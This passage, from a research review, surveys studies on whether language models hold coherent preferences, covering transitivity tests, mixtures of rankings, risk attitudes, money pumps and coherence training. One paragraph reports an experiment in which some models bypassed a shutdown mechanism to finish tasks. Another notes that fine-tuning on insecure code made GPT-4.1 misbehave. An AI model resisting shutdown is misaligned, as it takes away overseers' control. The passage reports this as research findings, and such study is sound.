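| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
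| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent these models are, and that reasoning matters more than size. GPT-5.4 Mini does better than the larger GPT-5.4 whether reasoning is on or off, but GLM-4.5 does worse with reasoning. The score is also flawed, because a model that answered "A" to everything would choose each version exactly half the time, and its flat curve would score 100 per cent because it never dips. Reasoning reduced the share of curves with a clear trend in all six models. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models responding less to the changes, and Opus 4.6, which has the highest score, has notably flat curves.

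The dips are nevertheless real, and the models could identify the better version of a statement. When Ajayi and colleagues asked them to choose directly between two versions, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time on average. A model that picks A over B, an improved A over A, and B over the improved A has made circular choices, which looks like a violation of transitivity. But a model with a gap between B and both versions of A could also make these choices. The models' answers were usually close to unanimous, but this doesn't rule out a gap, because Ajayi and colleagues set the sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's answers, to zero. At that setting a model always gives its most likely answer, so even a 51 to 49 lean looks unanimous.

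Ajayi and colleagues reject plain noise as the explanation because it should affect all subjects alike. Without reasoning, 68 per cent of curves about life and species passed, but only 38 per cent of those about personal freedom did. This argument isn't conclusive, because independent noise also causes more reversals when options are close in value. The study is good evidence against a precise utility function, but it doesn't show whether the models break transitivity, break completeness or respond to details of the wording. To tell these apart, one would have to test whether a model would give anything up to get B instead of the improved A.

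### Noise or several orderings

Under *strong stochastic transitivity*, if an agent chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it must choose A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. For example, an agent that picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time must pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. Any agent with one utility function and equal, independent noise on every option meets this condition, because the utility gap between A and C is at least as large as either of the other two gaps, and larger gaps make mistakes less likely. Choice frequencies that violate the condition therefore rule out this model of the agent.

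The next table shows which models can produce each of four patterns of choice. "Unequal noise" refers to Mazeika and colleagues' bell curves, which may have different spreads.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | One utility, equal noise | One utility, unequal noise | Mixture of orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 90% | yes | yes | yes |
| 92% | 58% | 65% | no | yes | yes |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | no | no | yes |
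| 90% | 90% | 70% | no | no | no |

The second row comes from average utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, with spreads of 0.5, 0.5 and 5. C's utility varies so much that C often beats even A. The third row comes from Jim's adviser, who chose whichever meeting place was nearer. The last row breaks the triangle inequality, although most of the choices in it agree with the ranking A, B, C.

Some papers on this subject use "random utility" to mean one utility function plus independent noise, while others use it to mean any mixture of rankings, which includes the first kind as a special case. Their results can therefore seem to conflict, because a model making the same choices may fail a "random utility" test in one paper and pass one in another.

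Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use the narrow meaning. They asked seven open-weight models to pick the funnier of two jokes, which of two people a runaway car should kill, the larger of two US cities, or which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each type of question had 50 items, and each model saw every pair of them in four wordings and both orders.

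In nearly every case, violations of strong stochastic transitivity were larger than one utility with equal noise could explain, and they remained significant when Chawla and colleagues looked at one wording and one order at a time. Unequal noise can also violate the condition, as the second row of the table shows, so these violations don't refute Mazeika and colleagues' version. But some violations are stronger. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, yet strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. If its majorities are reliable, even bell curves of unequal width can't produce this cycle.

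Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five noisy rankings. They hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the language model's choices on the hidden pairs. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking, and it helped most with the car dilemmas and the half-lives. The number of rankings varied widely by model and subject. Gemma 4 31B needed one for the car dilemmas but about three for the jokes.

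A model's second ranking may reflect a factual mistake rather than a second set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among the cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which suggests that it was confused about Denver's size. The method also can't distinguish a mixture of rankings from a single utility function with correlated errors, where misjudging one city makes misjudging another more likely. A mixture also can't explain Gemma 4 31B's answers to the car dilemmas, which violated the condition even though a single ranking fitted them best. Multiple rankings are therefore a good explanation for some of these models, but not for every violation.

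In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) use the wider meaning of random utility. They asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, covering seven moral principles such as loyalty and not causing physical harm. Each model judged six sets of short stories in two presentation orders, which gives 60 sets of choices. They turned reasoning off and read each model's probabilities directly from its first word of output, instead of estimating them from repeated answers.

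| Test | Sets that pass, of 60 | Models that pass after averaging, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking agrees with each choice at least half the time | 36 | 4 |
| One ranking agrees with each choice at least 90% of the time | 8 | 0 |
| Some mixture of orderings fits | 13 | 4 |

In 36 of the 60 sets of choices, all 21 pairs agree with one ranking. If a coin flip decided which of two principles a model favoured, that would happen only about once in 400 tries, so the models' choices usually have some order to them. But at least 23 of the 36 sets fit no mixture of orderings, as in the last row of the earlier table, so they also can't come from one utility function with independent noise on each option.

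Presentation order explains part of this. When Wasson and colleagues reversed the order of the two stories, either the ranking or its violations changed in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok almost reversed its ranking, moving physical harm from the worst wrong to the second least bad. People show the same kind of inconsistency when they respond to framing.

Buchanan and Foster found a milder form of the same problem. Within one prompt, a model gives each possible answer with probability proportional to exp(score/temperature), where the score is a number it computes for that answer. This is the formula for a noisy utility maximiser, with 1/temperature in place of β, so the answers to any single prompt fit it automatically. The scores describe stable preferences only if they stay the same from prompt to prompt. But moving an investment to a different place in the list could change its score,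 and so could adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the others. The rankings mostly stayed the same, and choices changed only when two investments were nearly tied.

### Risk, unknown odds and time

All these tests concern transitivity or completeness, but the expected-utility formula also depends on continuity and independence. Mazeika and colleagues compared each model's utility for a lottery with the expected utility of the lottery's outcomes, and found that the two were closer in more capable models. They averaged the errors, so their result doesn't show whether any model violates the axioms systematically, as in the Allais paradox.

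Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, wrote tests for all four axioms. Models violated the axioms less often with reasoning turned on. The researchers then studied one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. Given a choice between a sure sum and a gamble, it almost always chose the option with the higher average payout, and it treated stated probabilities nearly at face value. An agent that chooses this way has little reason to make Allais's choices.

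Qwen3-4B strongly preferred a bet with a known 50 per cent chance of winning to one with unknown odds, although nothing in the prompt suggested that the unknown odds were worse. Tak and colleagues call this ambiguity aversion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't cover this preference or the choices about Ellsberg's urn. The urn choices violate Savage's theory, but this preference doesn't, because a model might believe that its chance of winning the unknown bet is below one half. Ruling that out would require showing that the model also prefers the known odds when it bets on the opposite result.

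A prompt can easily override these preferences. When Tak and colleagues told models to imagine feeling mildly afraid, the models never gambled, whatever the payout. A model may take such a prompt as an instruction to play a frightened person, in which case it has a new task and hasn't contradicted itself. But a model that shows one attitude to risk under one prompt may not have the same attitude under another.

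Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of up to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, while an exponential one fitted poorly. If GPT-4o applied the same curve afresh as each date arrived, it would abandon its plans as the present-biased agent does. But every question had the same starting date, so the experiment did not test whether GPT-4o's choices would change as the dates approached.

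### Models that contradict themselves

A model may give different answers to the same question because the question is unclear or because the model is indifferent between the options. Graham and colleagues give an example relevant to the shutdown experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, in which some models bypassed a shutdown mechanism to finish their work. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later found that most of this resistance disappeared when the prompt stated that allowing shutdown took priority over the task.

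Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 questions with a clear meaning and either high stakes or an obvious good answer. Each model answered every question 20 times in its own words, and another language model sorted the answers into positions so that no agent could sincerely hold two of them at once. The researchers then calculated the entropy of the answers across these positions, which is 0 when all the answers are compatible and 0.69 when they divide evenly between two positions.

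Models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 0.06 on average and took only one position on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions. The exceptions were versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on narrow material, such as computer code with hidden security flaws. These versions scored 0.10 to 0.85 higher. Researchers study them because such training can make a model behave badly in unrelated ways. When asked 20 times to describe itself, the model trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities, whereas the original GPT-4.1 gave the same one every time.

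Independent noise around one utility function explains this poorly, because few of the questions were close calls. A separate preference ordering for each identity would fit better, but nobody has tested whether each identity has coherent preferences. The damage may also extend beyond preferences, since the two least coherent models lost 20 and 16 points on a test of school mathematics. When Graham and colleagues mixed ordinary material into the training data for two models with politically slanted views on economics, both models' coherence returned to normal.

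The ordinary models' high scores are compatible with Ajayi and colleagues' results. Graham and colleagues chose questions that would expose only glaring contradictions, while Ajayi and colleagues looked for small reversals between options that might be hard to compare. A model can answer consistently about medical emergencies but inconsistently about how much religious freedom is worth.

### Losses, effort and averages

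A user who lets a model trade or negotiate may lose money if the model's preferences or probabilities are inconsistent. Andrews (2026) reports in *Revealed Rationality* that *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, 2025) showed that one can construct money pumps against language models with intransitive preferences. The paper also constructed Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens, against models with inconsistent probabilities. *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that any system that works by predicting the next word must have intransitive preferences, so that someone can always exploit it.

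Even if that is true, it doesn't tell us how much a model would lose. A low rate of cycles can still leave many to exploit. Five hundred outcomes form about 20.7 million trios, so if only one trio in a thousand were a cycle, a dealer would have more than 20,000 to choose from. He may not need a cycle at all if the model tends to choose the option labelled "A" whenever two options are close. He can label the trade he wants "A", then offer the reverse trade in the same way, and charge a tiny fee both times. As with the dealer who rewords his offers, this isn't evidence against any axiom, but the user still loses the fees. A model that could see its earlier trades might refuse to trade back, as Thornley's rule requires, but a dealer can remove that protection by starting a new conversation for each offer.

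Fitted utilities can also fail to predict what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utility functions to seven models' choices about saving people of different nationalities and religions, saving animal species, and adopting policies. The functions correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting. Zhou and Ackerman then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, which gave a model that preferred the outcome a reason to write better.

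Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake compared 8,400 pairs of texts. They preferred the text written for the more valued outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have written better, because texts written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8 per cent of their comparisons. The models also wrote no better for a valued outcome than for no outcome at all. This counts against the explanation that even a less valued outcome, such as saving fewer favoured animals, was worth some effort.

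The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they did react to some imaginary stakes. When winning would fund something harmful, their texts won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with texts written for no particular cause. A utility function fitted to the letters a model picks therefore may not govern anything else the model does. Mazeika and colleagues had more success with open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, where the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That still tests one stated choice against another. Wang and colleagues did make models act on their choices, but they measured which task a model picked and not how hard it tried.

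The third practical problem is that an average ranking may not match any answer a user sees. Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over its twelve sets of choices, and four of the five models then appeared to share nearly the same sensible ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that average ranking matched none of the twelve sets. Gemini's averages fit a mixture of orderings, although its choices did not fit one in any individual set. Averaging can hide circular preferences that run in opposite directions, as in Birnbaum's example.

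Averages also mislead in comparisons between models. Chawla and colleagues found pairs of models whose overall rankings of the car dilemmas agreed although some of the rankings within their mixtures conflicted, and other pairs that disagreed overall but had one of those rankings in common. Each answer a user gets comes from whichever ranking is active, so two models with the same average can give quite different advice.

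### Training for coherence

Andrews proposes using the axioms to train models as well as to test them. A developer could generate artificial choices, measure how far the model's answers are from fitting any utility function, and penalise that distance during training. Nobody would have to supply the right answers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem relies on continuity, which places no constraint on a finite list of choices, so Andrews uses related theorems that apply to finite data.

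One of these, due to the economist Sydney Afriat, concerns shopping. Suppose a model spends $9 on fruit on each of two days:

| Day | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | What it buys | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples and 1 orange | $6 |
| 2 | $1 | $2 | 1 apple and 4 oranges | $6 |

Each day the model could have bought the other day's basket and had $3 left for more fruit. If it prefers more fruit to less, its choices imply that each basket is better than the other, which is impossible. The model's score is the fraction to which both budgets must shrink before its choices stop contradicting each other. Here the score is 2/3, because a $6 budget leaves nothing over after buying the other basket. The penalty, which measures the size of the mistake, is the remaining 1/3. A model whose choices fit a utility function scores 1.

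Simple versions of this task may teach a model little. In a study by Chen and colleagues that Andrews cites, GPT-3.5 already averaged more than 0.997 when dividing a budget between two goods. Andrews expects harder problems to reveal more mistakes. Training can probably reduce those mistakes. In several experiments Andrews cites, training made models' probability estimates more coherent, and in one the improvement carried over to new tasks.

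The penalty would work best on mistakes within one setting. Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster or an investor, because it isn't clear that different roles should have the same beliefs or preferences. A model with a different coherent utility function for each role would avoid the penalty in every batch but still be inconsistent overall. Penalising every departure from a utility function could also remove gaps that a developer wanted to keep, such as Thornley's gap between shorter and longer runs.

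The penalty also doesn't affect which preferences a model ends up with. Developers can influence those separately, as Buchanan and Foster did when they fine-tuned a model to have a chosen attitude to risk. Andrews warns that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and goals. The penalty would not apply to a model that consistently valued one Japanese life as much as ten American ones.
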